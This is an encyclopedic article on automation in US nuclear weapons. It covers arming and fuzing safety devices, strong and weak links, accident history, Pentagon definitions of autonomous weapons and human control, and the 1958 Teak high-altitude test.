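# Automation in nuclear weapons: safety and arming checks compared with automatic launch decisions

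## The steps between a warning and a nuclear explosion

Automation in nuclear weapons is the use of machines to carry out some of the steps between the first sign of an attack and a nuclear explosion, with no person acting at that moment. It is as old as the weapons themselves. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 used clocks, pressure switches and radar to detonate at a height its designers had chosen. Modern weapons are more automated. A warhead, which contains the nuclear explosive and the parts that set it off, stays locked until its sensors detect the acceleration, altitude or flight path of a real delivery. A ballistic missile steers itself after leaving its silo or submarine.

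Safety and arming devices such as locks and timers do not give the order to use a nuclear weapon. In the United States, only the president can give that order, and other people pass it on and carry it out. Engineers could in principle replace the order too, by connecting warning sensors directly to launch equipment. This would create an automatic launch decision, meaning that a machine's output starts the launch and no person authorizes it at that time. The Soviet Union built a system in the 1980s that went part of the way toward this, and a few American writers have since proposed one for the United States.

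### From warning to detonation

The table shows the steps in a US launch in response to a missile attack. A delivery vehicle is the missile, aircraft or other carrier that takes a warhead or bomb to its target. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces.

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
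|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track the missiles. | Crews watch the incoming data around the clock. |
| Assessment | Computers combine the tracks and estimate where and when the missiles will land. | Officers judge whether the attack is real and report to senior commanders and the president. |
| Decision | Secure links connect the president with advisers. | The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and how. |
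| Order | Networks carry a coded message to missile crews, submarines and bombers. | The president confirms his or her identity. Officers write and send the message. |
| Launch | Launch equipment stays locked until it receives the right inputs, then starts the missile. | Crews check that the message is genuine and act together to launch. |
| Flight | The missile steers itself and releases its warheads toward targets already in its memory. | Nobody controls a missile in flight. A bomber crew flies its aircraft and can still turn back. |
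| Arming | Sensors in the weapon measure whether its flight matches the intended one. | A person has to enter a separate signal of intent. |
| Detonation | A fuze senses the right height, contact or time, and the weapon fires. | Nobody acts. Planners chose the height or time beforehand. |

People carry out most of the steps in the upper half of the table and very few in the lower half. For a land-based missile fired at another continent, the last human action comes roughly half an hour before the explosion.

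A real launch may differ from the sequence in the table. US policy does not rule out using nuclear weapons first, so a president could order a launch with no warning of an attack, and the sequence would then begin at the decision. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, and commanders can call them back during the flight. The table lists arming as one step, but people do their part of it before the automatic part begins.

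Every row describes the United States, for which unusually detailed information is available. The eight other states with nuclear weapons are Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most of them publish principles on this subject but very little about how their weapons work. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements in favour of human control from the first six of those states and the United States, but it also notes that no agreed definitions or guidelines exist for putting the principle into practice. Even without documents, one can infer that any warhead meant to explode above the ground needs an automatic fuze, but not whether a Chinese or Pakistani warhead also needs a separate signal from a person.

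### Arming, fuzing and firing

Engineers divide the last part of the sequence into three functions. Arming makes the weapon ready to explode. Until then, barriers and open switches keep electrical energy away from the parts that could set off the explosive. Fuzing determines when the weapon should explode, whether at a certain height, on contact with the ground or after a set time. Firing sends the energy that sets off the weapon's conventional high explosive, which compresses the nuclear material until it can sustain a chain reaction.

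An armed weapon may never explode. If the fuze never senses the condition that triggers it, or the firing energy never arrives, the weapon is a dud. Safety engineers worry most about energy reaching the explosive in a weapon that nobody meant to arm.

American designers guard against this with two separate signals, which the Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* describes in general terms. The first signal represents human intent. The weapon cannot store it, so a person has to enter it. The second represents the right trajectory, and the weapon often stores it in a subsystem that senses whether the warhead is moving along its prescribed path. This automatic measurement is called trajectory sensing ("environmental sensing" in older sources). Each signal opens its own strong link, a rugged safety switch, so arming requires both a person's input and an automatic measurement.

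### Always and never

This arrangement reflects two demands that weapon designers call "always/never". The weapon must work when ordered and must not work otherwise. In the same chapter, the Department of Defense gives the official American version, which is that the weapon must always explode on its chosen target "when authorized by the President" and must "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason".

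"Always" requires reliability, the probability that the weapon performs as its designers intended, while "never" requires safety, which engineers pursue by studying how things fail. A part that fails half the time is far too unreliable, but it may be perfectly safe if every failure leaves the weapon inoperable. For that reason, American designers rely mostly on passive protection, which has to work in an accident even if nobody is there to intervene.

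The department defines "never" with three probability limits. Before a weapon has received its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. Normal conditions include transport, storage and wartime use up to the moment of detonation. In abnormal conditions, such as an aircraft crash, a shipboard fire or a lightning strike, the limit is one in a million per accident before the enabling signals arrive. If the high explosive starts to detonate at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The department counts any release of nuclear energy above that yield as a nuclear detonation.

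These figures are design requirements. No one could confirm a one-in-a-billion figure by trial, so confidence in it has to come from analysis and from tests of the parts. After an accident such as a fire, a warhead must still be safe, even though it no longer has to work.

The two demands compete to some extent, because a lock that must open before the weapon can explode may fail to open when it should. Less sensitive high explosive is much harder to set off by accident, but it is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, and some weapons cannot accommodate it. The department acknowledges that designers trade safety features against performance and that not every US warhead has every available feature, but it maintains that all US warheads meet the limits above.

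The words "when authorized by the President" raise a further difficulty, because a sensor can measure acceleration, pressure or heat but not authorization. The weapon receives a signal that stands for the president's order, and that signal is only as reliable as the chain of people and equipment that produced it. The "never" half of the rule therefore depends on launch codes and crews as well as on the parts inside the warhead. The devices and procedures that allow authorized use and block unauthorized use are together called use control.

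### Automatic, autonomous, in the loop, on the loop

A device is automatic if it performs a set action when a set condition is met, without anyone having to do anything at that moment. Thermostats and fuzes are both automatic. A device can be automatic regardless of how sophisticated it is or how serious the consequences of its action are.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, uses "autonomous" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Selecting a target means determining that it "is to be engaged". Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only the targets, or groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. They may still find and track targets, home in on the one the operator picked, and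 time their own shots.

The version now in force, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines the weapon as acting without further intervention "by an operator", where the older text had "a human operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The change is small because the new directive defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out.

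This version of the directive may not last long. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but later that month Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report drawing on The Washington Post, described the revision as still under way.

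"Human in the loop" is a looser phrase, and writers often credit it to the wrong document. The Arms Control Association says that in 2012 the department defined human-in-the-loop weapons as needing "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". Neither that wording nor the phrase "human in the loop" appears in the 2012 directive. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The directive required senior review for autonomous weapons outside certain exemptions, and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that the 2023 text retains.

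US government pledges on nuclear weapons have used the phrase since October 2022. It also appears in the military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, citing a Bloomberg report. The doctrine contrasts systems in which "a human initiates actions" with possible future ones in which AI initiates them while a human monitors.

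A nuclear weapons system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person authorizes the action. A system with a human on the loop can act by itself while a person watches and is able to stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because communications have failed or the person has died, only the system with a human on the loop will act.

Neither phrase is an agreed legal category, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes, and how much control a person has depends on the system's design, how a military deploys it, and whether there is time to intervene. The 2012 directive's class of human-supervised weapons assumes that operators can halt an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Nobody can call a ballistic missile back, so a person on the loop of a nuclear launch would have time to intervene only before the missile left the ground.

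### A warhead that times its own explosion

After launch, a nuclear warhead travels to its target without human intervention. Its sensors detect the flight, the warhead arms, and its fuze determines when it explodes. In the ordinary sense of the term, this makes it an autonomous weapon, and the most destructive kind ever built.

Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target, not on how long the weapon operates without human help. A nuclear warhead operates without people for its whole flight, but it is not autonomous by this definition because people decided to launch it and chose its target, and it has no means of choosing another. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, as long as people decide which targets to engage. The directive does not mention nuclear weapons,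 so this applies its terms by analogy.

The definition works less well in the opposite case. Suppose a computer launched missiles by itself whenever its sensors registered an attack, using targets that officers had all loaded years earlier. Because the missiles would engage only targets that human operators had selected, the whole system would fit the directive's description of a semi-autonomous weapon, read literally, even though no person had authorized the launch.

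That reading is open to dispute. If selecting a target means determining that it "is to be engaged", then the officers only drew up a list, and the computer makes the determination at the moment of launch. This interpretation seems better, but it has to be argued for, and a government that wanted to call such a system semi-autonomous could cite the text in support. The difficulty comes from the words "once activated". They suit a missile battery that a crew switches on to defend a ship, where the question is what the battery may shoot at afterwards. Nuclear targets are usually chosen long in advance, which leaves open who or what activates the weapon.

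## How strong links and weak links prevent an accidental explosion

The first American nuclear bombs were safe from accidental nuclear detonation until the crew completed them in flight. The crew kept the nuclear material in a removable capsule, apart from the bomb and its high explosive, and inserted it on the way to the target. If the aircraft crashed before then, the explosive might go off, but it could not cause a nuclear detonation. A bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 was carrying a bomb without its capsule inserted. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, by Plummer and Greenwood, calls this method "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety", because no weapon existed until it was assembled. Both men worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming, firing and safety systems of US warheads.

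Designers abandoned this method by the end of the 1950s. Assembly took time, and commanders who feared a surprise attack wanted weapons that were ready at once. Capsules also exposed workers to more radiation and made the nuclear material harder to keep track of, as Wolfgang (2012) points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*. In 1952 aircraft began to carry bombs outside the fuselage, where the crew could not reach them, so designers added an electric screw-jack to push the capsule in. This created a new hazard because an accident might start the motor, as Kidder notes in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, a 1991 report to Congress from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Missiles were also a problem, since nobody could insert a capsule into a warhead in flight. In 1957 designers changed to sealed weapons. These leave the factory with the nuclear material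 already inside the high explosive, so safety came to depend on keeping energy away from a complete weapon.

### What accidents do to a weapon

The Department of Defense counted 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced a nuclear detonation. Two spread radioactive material over a wide area. Both happened during airborne alert, the practice of keeping bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air in case of an attack.

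On 17 January 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying four bombs collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain, and both aircraft crashed. Searchers found one bomb on land and recovered another from the sea in April. The high explosive in the other two detonated when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from Thule Air Base in Greenland. Fire destroyed its four bombs. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, reports that the high explosive in all four detonated. Clean-up crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the crash.

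In September 1980, a repairman in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell about seventy feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. Some eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded and threw the missile out through the silo door. The accident killed one person, but recovery teams found the warhead intact, with no radioactive contamination.

A record of 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if each accident had a 9 percent chance of causing a detonation, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 32 did. Some of the accidents involved bombs without their capsules, which could not have produced a nuclear detonation. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Sandia's safety engineers concluded in the late 1960s that there had been too few accidents for a meaningful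 calculation.

### Why the early safety analysis failed

Designers in the 1950s relied on switches that left an air gap between the firing signals and the critical parts. Small motors powered by the aircraft's ordinary direct-current supply closed most of these switches. In a crash, a loose wire could send the motors the same current that a crew member would send to arm the bomb. According to a later memo by a Sandia engineer, a single switch of this kind kept a falling bomb from detonating at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961.

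Analysts tried to calculate the danger with computer models, fault trees and large tables of probabilities, all of which needed figures for how a weapon's parts would behave in a crash or fire. They assumed that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon and that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuits, so they were relying on accident damage to make the weapon safe. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood found no technical basis for some of these assumptions. A short circuit might instead leave the weapon working and spread the damage in unpredictable directions.

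More elaborate fault trees could not have corrected this, because the error was in their input figures. The models also treated one hazard at a time, although accidents can combine several. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident on an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire. Its bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

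When Sandia's engineers finally tested parts under such conditions, the results shocked them. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Circuit boards melted and shorted to other places, and an impact could force a switch closed. Weaver describes a "burned board room" where the engineers showed the charred hardware to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials.

### The 1968 limits

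Officials had also disagreed about how much risk to accept. An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum yearly chance of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, Weaver writes, it was often unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or to all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

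The Pentagon's current handbook limits the probability of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT to 1 in 10⁹ per warhead lifetime in normal environments and 1 in 10⁶ per exposure or accident in abnormal ones. These limits originated in the Walske criteria, which Carl Walske sent to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for building warheads, on 14 March 1968, seven weeks after the Thule crash. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which connected the Pentagon with the commission.

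The second limit applies once an accident has happened. Walske's wording ruled out a method some agencies had used before 1968, which was to multiply the probability of a detonation in an accident by the probability of the accident itself. Under that method, if a crash had one chance in a thousand of occurring, an agency could accept a weapon a thousand times more likely to detonate in the crash.

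Both limits, however, cover only detonations that result from malfunctioning components, with no input signals except specified ones such as those for monitoring. They apply only until the firing system receives the prearm signal, which in Walske's letter meant launch. A weapon could meet both limits and still explode after someone ordered a launch by mistake.

The third requirement, one-point safety, concerns the warhead's high explosive. To produce a large nuclear yield, the explosive has to start detonating at several places almost simultaneously, so that it compresses the plutonium evenly. A bullet or a crash is more likely to set it off at one point. The 1968 criteria set the one-in-a-million limit for this case and require the nuclear design itself to provide the protection, without a separate safing device.

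Kidder questioned that last condition. A mechanical safing device can protect against detonations at several points, so a warhead with one might be safer than an inherently one-point safe warhead without one. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990), an expert panel's report to a committee of Congress, Drell, Foster and Townes also wanted the government to re-examine the condition. The panel was also concerned because new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown that the older two-dimensional ones were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than officials had believed.

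A warhead's electrical system needs its own protection because one-point safety does not help if electrical energy reaches the detonators and fires them together, as it would in wartime. Kidder writes that in a sealed warhead without mechanical safing, firing the detonators almost simultaneously would surely cause a large nuclear yield.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia developed that protection, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), in 1972, and it entered the stockpile in 1977 on a version of the B61 bomb. Earlier designers had tried to predict what each kind of accident would do to the whole weapon. ENDS designers instead put the parts that matter most into one small region, designed to fail safely whatever happened to the rest.

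The first principle is isolation. A metal barrier surrounds the parts that could set off the weapon and blocks electrical energy from outside, including lightning. The space inside is called the exclusion region. A complete barrier would also block the energy needed to detonate the weapon intentionally, so the barrier needs a gateway, which is a strong link.

Incompatibility means that the gateway must not open in response to a signal that an accident could easily supply, such as a common mains voltage or the steady current from an aircraft's electrical system. A strong link opens only when it receives its own unique signal, a complex pattern of pulses. Engineers compare each pattern with the signals that lightning, static electricity and damaged wiring can generate, and they put the odds of an accidental match at far less than one in a million.

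A long enough fire will weaken even barriers made of exotic alloys, and the exclusion region will eventually lose its integrity. The third principle, inoperability, addresses this with a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to explode and that fails early in an accident. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. Designers build it with materials that melt at a relatively low temperature, so a fire ruins it permanently while the strong links are still intact. Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to give way long before the steel sprinkler head does.

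If a fire heats the strong link faster than a weak link some distance away, the strong link could fail before the weak link does. Designers therefore try to place the two side by side, although there is not always room inside a warhead.

### A signal's path through a strong link

A strong link contains a driver, a pattern discriminator, an energy control element and a status monitor. The driver is a motor or solenoid, which turns electricity into movement. It can run on ordinary current, the kind an accident is likely to supply, so it has no direct connection to the energy control element, which lets energy through.

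The pattern discriminator sits between them. It takes movements from two independent drivers and advances only if they arrive in one particular order. Elliott compares it to a maze, with the unique signal as the route out. If every movement is correct, the discriminator reaches the end and operates the energy control element, which completes a path into the exclusion region. In some strong links, this element is a set of electrical contacts. In others, it completes a magnetic or optical path, or brings a small explosive pellet into line between a detonator and the main charge.

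Most strong links lock if one movement is wrong, and further pulses can then neither advance the mechanism nor return it to the start. Without this lock, a damaged circuit could keep sending random pulses until a sequence matched. If each sequence had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the chance of a match after ten thousand sequences would be about 1 percent. With the lock, only the first sequence could match, so the chance would stay at one in a million. The lock also means that in wartime, a faulty signal from a legitimate crew would leave the weapon a dud.

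Designers have kept these devices mechanical because they can predict how metal parts will behave in a crash or fire. A discriminator made from circuit boards would be harder to predict, as the burned hardware had shown. Strong links are hard to build, even though their logic is simple. An electrical strong link in the W76-1, a submarine missile warhead, has 180 unique parts and 250 pieces in all, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, and workers assemble the tiny parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

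### Multiplying the barriers

The panel led by Drell judged that a single strong link could isolate a warhead with a failure probability below one in a thousand. The limit for accidents is one in a million. Designers could in theory build one device that reliable, but they could hardly prove it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need about three million. Wolfgang's estimate is lower, at tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, but even that is far more than the country would ever install in weapons.

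Designers instead put separate barriers in series, which is the principle of independence. Wolfgang works through a notional warhead that represents no real design. It has an internal safety switch followed by two strong links, and each has a probability of 10⁻³ of letting energy through when it should not. In normal conditions all three barriers are in place:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

This just meets the limit of one in a billion. Now suppose that a transport accident brings the warhead into contact with a fallen power line. Wolfgang assumes that the accident has damaged and bypassed the internal switch, so that only the strong links remain:

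10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

The result again meets the limit for accidents with no margin. The weak link is still intact in this case, so only the strong links block the current.

In the third case, a fuel fire burns around the warhead while the power line is still live. As the strong links heat up, the figure of 10⁻³ no longer applies to them and nobody can say what the right figure would be, so multiplying probabilities is no longer useful. Safety now depends on the weak link failing before the strong links do. Wolfgang compares them to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in a fire, where the ice cream bar melts first. Once the weak link has failed, energy may get past the strong links, but the weapon can no longer fire.

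This arithmetic assumes that the barriers fail independently. In general, the probability that two barriers both fail equals the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed. If both strong links contain metal from the same flawed batch, the second probability may be far higher than one in a thousand.

Suppose each barrier still fails one time in a thousand, but some of those failures have a common cause that defeats every barrier at once. In this simple model, the common-cause failures quickly spoil the result.

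| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers fail together | Three barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a common cause accounts for only 1 percent of failures, the two-barrier warhead exceeds its limit by a factor of about 11, and the three-barrier warhead exceeds its limit by a factor of 10,000. The third barrier then adds almost no protection. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still meet its limit of one failure in a thousand.

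Designers give the two strong links different mechanisms and different unique signals so that a flaw in one is less likely to appear in the other. Ideally, each strong link would also have its own kind of weak link and its own way of passing energy, but Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that limited space and a shortage of acceptable weak links sometimes prevent this. Weaver adds that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

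### How the stockpile caught up

The new devices spread slowly. Almost every weapon of the 1970s needed changes to meet ENDS fully, but neither the military nor the laboratories wanted to pay for a general refit, so they mostly waited until each type was due for replacement. At the start of 1990, 52 percent of the stockpile had ENDS. According to the panel, the rest did not meet the safety criteria the government had set 22 years earlier.

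One example of the delay is the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers, whose warhead had no ENDS. The loaded bombers stood beside active runways, where a fire during an engine start or a crash by another aircraft could have reached them. Officials had heard repeated warnings since 1974, but the Secretary of Defense did not take the missile off the alert bombers until June 1990, after the concerns had become public.

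In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links operated by unique signals. Adding these links was difficult because the weapons' firing systems had little or no room for them, and Sandia was working on much smaller ones.

Retirement seems to have removed most of the weapons without ENDS from the stockpile. Kidder's 1991 table gives the lowest safety grade to the W62, a warhead for the land-based Minuteman III missile that entered service in 1970 without ENDS. Elliott still included it in his 2005 list of the stockpile, but it is absent from Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (2019). According to Kidder, every type in the Sandia document had ENDS except the B61-11 bomb, a later adaptation of a model that had it. Elliott's table lists two B61 models and the W80 cruise missile warhead as lacking ENDS, but Kidder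 is the better source because he worked at a weapons laboratory, while Elliott compiled his table largely from secondary sources. Wolfgang, who also worked at a weapons laboratory, stated in 2012 that all modern US weapon systems follow the ENDS principles.

Newer strong links have replaced some of the early ones. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds US warheads, began producing the W76-1 with two strong links in 2008 and later completed the conversion, according to ExecutiveGov's *NNSA Completes Navy W76-1 Nuclear Warhead Modernization Effort*. NNSA says it has also completed the B61-12 bomb, which has new strong and weak links. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The weapons will work* describes how the other submarine missile warhead, the W88, received a new arming, fuzing and firing system and a connector that protects against lightning. Workers finished the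 last of these updated warheads in November 2025, according to Seapower's *As W88 Warhead Production Ends, Sandia Looks to Next Phase* (2026).

Better strong links do not make the explosive safer. They would not have prevented the contamination at Palomares, where the impact set off the high explosive without any signal. Insensitive high explosive reduces that danger. In the panel's comparison, conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. But the insensitive kind carries only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. When the Navy chose an explosive for the W88 in 1983, using it would have meant a modest cut in each warhead's yield, a loss of perhaps a tenth of the missile's range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The Navy chose the conventional explosive, and the recent upgrade replaced it with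 new explosive of the same type.

The W78, now the older of the two Minuteman III warheads, also has electrical protection and uses conventional explosive. NNSA plans to replace it with the W87-1 (NNSA, 2024), and the Department of Defense has projected the first production unit for about 2030.

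## How a weapon checks that it has been launched or dropped

A modern US warhead has two strong links. A person's signal opens the intent strong link. The weapon often stores the signal that opens the trajectory strong link, so the protection that link provides depends on how well the weapon's sensors can distinguish a delivery from an accident.

According to Plummer and Greenwood, one of the main lessons of the 1950s and 1960s was that accidents often resemble deliberate deliveries. A bomb that falls out of an aircraft that is breaking apart moves much like one that a crew drops on purpose. Designers therefore combine several measurements, each of which rules out some accidents but not others.

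### What the sensors measure

The simplest check is whether the weapon has separated from its launcher or aircraft. A cable, rod or electrical contact connects the two, and the connection opens when they part. This is good evidence that the weapon has left its carrier, but it doesn't show why. The connection also opens if the aircraft breaks up in the air, or if a missile rises a few feet and drops back onto the pad.

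Acceleration is stronger evidence if it lasts. A missile's engine pushes for minutes, while a crash is over in a fraction of a second, even though the crash may be far more violent. The useful quantity is the change in speed, which for a steady push is the acceleration multiplied by the time:

Δv = a × t

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a missile accelerates at five times gravity for one minute. It gains

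5 × 9.8 m/s² × 60 s ≈ 2,900 m/s

A crate that falls one metre onto concrete and stops within a centimetre experiences about a hundred times gravity, but for less than 5 milliseconds, and its speed changes by only 4.4 m/s. A truck that hits a wall at 100 km/h loses 28 m/s, however hard the wall is. A sensor that responds only to sustained acceleration will not respond to either. The explosion in the Titan II silo in 1980 threw the missile about a thousand feet, a clear case of separation without sustained acceleration. An accident in which a rocket engine burns, such as an unintended launch, is the most likely to pass this check.

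Some early safety devices also drew their energy from the missile's acceleration, as Plummer and Greenwood note, so they had no power source while the warhead was in a bunker.

Timers measure the time since an earlier event. On early bombs they often kept the weapon from arming until it was clear of the aircraft, as the historian Wellerstein explains in *The final switch* (2013). A timer adds little evidence of its own that the weapon has been launched or dropped, because a timer started by a crash will run out just as it would over a target.

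Air pressure falls with height, so a pressure switch can indicate that a bomb has come down to a chosen altitude. The reading alone cannot distinguish a falling bomb from one in a bunker near sea level, where the air is already at ground pressure. Designers could require low pressure followed by higher pressure, but a bomber landing with its bombs aboard would produce the same change. Pressure is therefore better evidence when combined with a check that the bomb has separated from the aircraft. Even together, the two checks cannot distinguish a deliberate drop from a bomb falling out of a damaged aircraft.

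Designers can also require the events to occur in a set order. Five events can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, so an accident that shuffled them at random would produce the right order less than 1 percent of the time. This requirement helps protect against electrical faults, which can send signals in any order, but it is much less useful against an accidental fall. A bomb has to leave the aircraft before it drops and drop before it hits the ground, so an accidental release produces these events in the same order as a deliberate one.

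### A missile from the pad to re-entry

Sensors on a ballistic missile can measure more than sensors on a bomb can. During boost, the missile leaves its launcher and its engines push the warhead forward for several minutes. After the engines stop, the warhead coasts through space and an onboard accelerometer reads almost zero, because gravity accelerates the sensor and the warhead equally. On re-entry, the air slows the warhead violently, and the accelerometer registers a force opposite to the engines' push.

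A crash or fire seems unlikely to reproduce this whole series. A warhead that falls from an aircraft is also nearly weightless at first, but air resistance soon ends that, and there is no long push before the fall. The Department of Defense uses the ballistic missile as its example because the missile leaves the atmosphere and returns to it predictably. The department does not specify which quantities each warhead measures.

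The US Army's Redstone missile of the 1950s checked its trajectory before arming. Its guidance computer calculated how far the missile's speed and position differed from the planned ones. According to Elliott, Kennedy and Grau's *Operation of Missile Carrier for Very-High-Altitude Nuclear Detonations* (1959), the arming system monitored this result for several seconds after the engine had stopped, because one good reading would not have shown that the missile was going to stay on course. The system blocked arming if the missile had strayed too far or if the computer was giving incorrect values.

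### What happens after a wrong trajectory

The Department of Defense writes that any deviation from the predictable path "will incapacitate the weapon". If the sensors never detect the expected events, the trajectory strong link never receives its signal and stays shut. If it receives a wrong signal, it locks. "Incapacitate" could also mean that the weapon damages itself beyond use, but the published descriptions of US strong links do not say so, and neither the department nor Plummer and Greenwood mention a part that breaks or burns out after a deviation.

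The difference hardly matters for a warhead in flight, because it will come down as a dud either way. It matters more to the people who recover the warhead, because a locked switch leaves the explosive and the nuclear material unchanged. Neither source explains whether technicians can reset a locked switch or have to replace it.

"Any deviation" also cannot be literally true, because no missile follows its planned path exactly. Designers have to decide how far a missile may stray before the check blocks arming. Narrow limits will make duds of some usable weapons, while wide limits may allow the warhead to arm on a flight that has gone badly wrong, as happened in a US nuclear test in 1958.

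### The Redstone study and the Teak test

In 1957 the United States was preparing to launch two Redstone missiles from Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and explode their warheads at very high altitude. The tests, called Teak and Orange, were part of a series named Operation Hardtack. About 50 people would have to stay on the atoll during each launch. Major Roger Ray, Lieutenant Colonel G. P. Elliott (not the Elliott who surveyed US safety devices in 2005) and W. J. Denison of Sandia examined what could go wrong. Their findings appear in the Safety Working Group's *Report on a Study of the Safety Aspects of UHA and VHA*, dated 21 October 1957.

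The first safeguard was a removable cable. Without it, no firing voltage could reach the warhead's detonating system. The arming party was to keep the cable until shortly before launch. The group judged that there was essentially no chance of a nuclear detonation before then, even in a fire.

The automatic checks began at liftoff. The launch equipment energized a relay in the missile. When the missile left the pad, the relay lost its current and dropped out, sending a signal that unlocked the timers in the arming system. If the relay dropped out before the engine began to build thrust, an interlock stopped the launch. During the flight, catches inside a safing and arming device still held the arming switches open. One catch depended on a weight that moved under the missile's acceleration, and another on the guidance check. The switches could close only after a further signal, sent once the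 engine had stopped.

The group then considered accidents in which some of these steps had already happened. If the missile rose a few feet and fell back without breaking up, the relay would have dropped out and the timers would be running as in a normal flight. For a detonation to occur, the safing and arming device would still have to malfunction in two ways, by bypassing the guidance check and by letting the weight move without the usual push. A fire would add little to this danger, because the parts most vulnerable to fire would already have operated normally.

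If the missile flew farther before it fell, safety depended mainly on how long the flight lasted. In a very short flight, the impact would destroy the warhead before it could arm. After a long flight, the warhead would explode too far away to hurt the launch crew. Flights of intermediate length were dangerous. In some of them, the engine would have burned long enough to move the weight as it would in a normal launch, which left the guidance check as the main barrier.

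The group estimated the overall probability of a hazardous nuclear detonation at no more than one in ten million, and that risk applied only to the area around Bikini. It admitted that its estimates for individual parts rested on judgement, with no statistics to support them, but argued that the results were so small that even large errors would not change its conclusion. That argument does not hold if a single cause can make several parts fail.

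Some of the missile data deserved more suspicion. The Army Ballistic Missile Agency, which developed the Redstone, calculated a 99.99 percent chance that everything would work between booster separation and the explosion. It had launched 30 Redstones by then. Even 30 flights without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the success rate was above about 90 percent.

The group's estimate also depended on treating any explosion more than 90,000 feet (about 27 kilometres) from an inhabited area as harmless. In April 1958 commanders moved the tests to Johnston Island because the flashes might have damaged the eyes of people on atolls within several hundred miles of Bikini.

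The monitoring circuits could show that switches had not operated and timers were at zero, but not that every catch was in place or that the acceleration weights were latched. The group therefore assumed that technicians would open and inspect each device. The technicians were to install it only after the missile was standing upright, so that a knock during handling could not disturb the parts they had checked.

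Teak flew on 31 July 1958. The missile should have tilted toward the south, but its control system never received the commands to do so, and it climbed almost straight up. The working group had analysed this type of accident beforehand and expected the guidance check to be the only normal signal missing. The warhead armed and exploded at an altitude of 76 kilometres, within about 50 metres of the planned height. The explosion was roughly 11 kilometres off horizontally, almost directly above the launch site.

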